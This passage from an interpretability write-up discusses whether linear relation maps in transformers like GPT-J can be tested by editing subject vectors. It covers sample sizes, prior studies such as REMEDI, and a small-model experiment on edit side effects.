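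Existing data would be enough to detect a gap for some relations but not for others. With about 90 known CEOs, a success rate of 31% has a standard error of about 5 points, so a gap of 20 points would be easy to see. For capital cities, GPT-J answers only 16 test cases correctly, so each one changes the score by about 6 points.

Several studies have done parts of this experiment. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues compared map edits with the oracle but not with a prompt. Hernandez, Li and Andreas compared edits with prompts, but their method, REMEDI, covers all relations at once, so its success is weak evidence about whether any one relation has a linear map.

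*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* comes closest to the test of side effects. It trained small one-layer models on 4,096 invented subjects with up to 16 relations each. The experimenters used a linear map for each relation to find the smallest change to a subject's vector that should swap one attribute. They then checked whether the answer changed and whether the answers for the subject's other relations stayed the same. Models with enough capacity did well on both checks, and inverting only the strongest directions of the map gave the cleanest edits, as it did in GPT-J. When the vectors were too small for the number of facts, most errors came from the model giving the subject's attribute for a different relation. The experiment had no prompting condition, and the facts were random, so there were no related properties for the maps to share.
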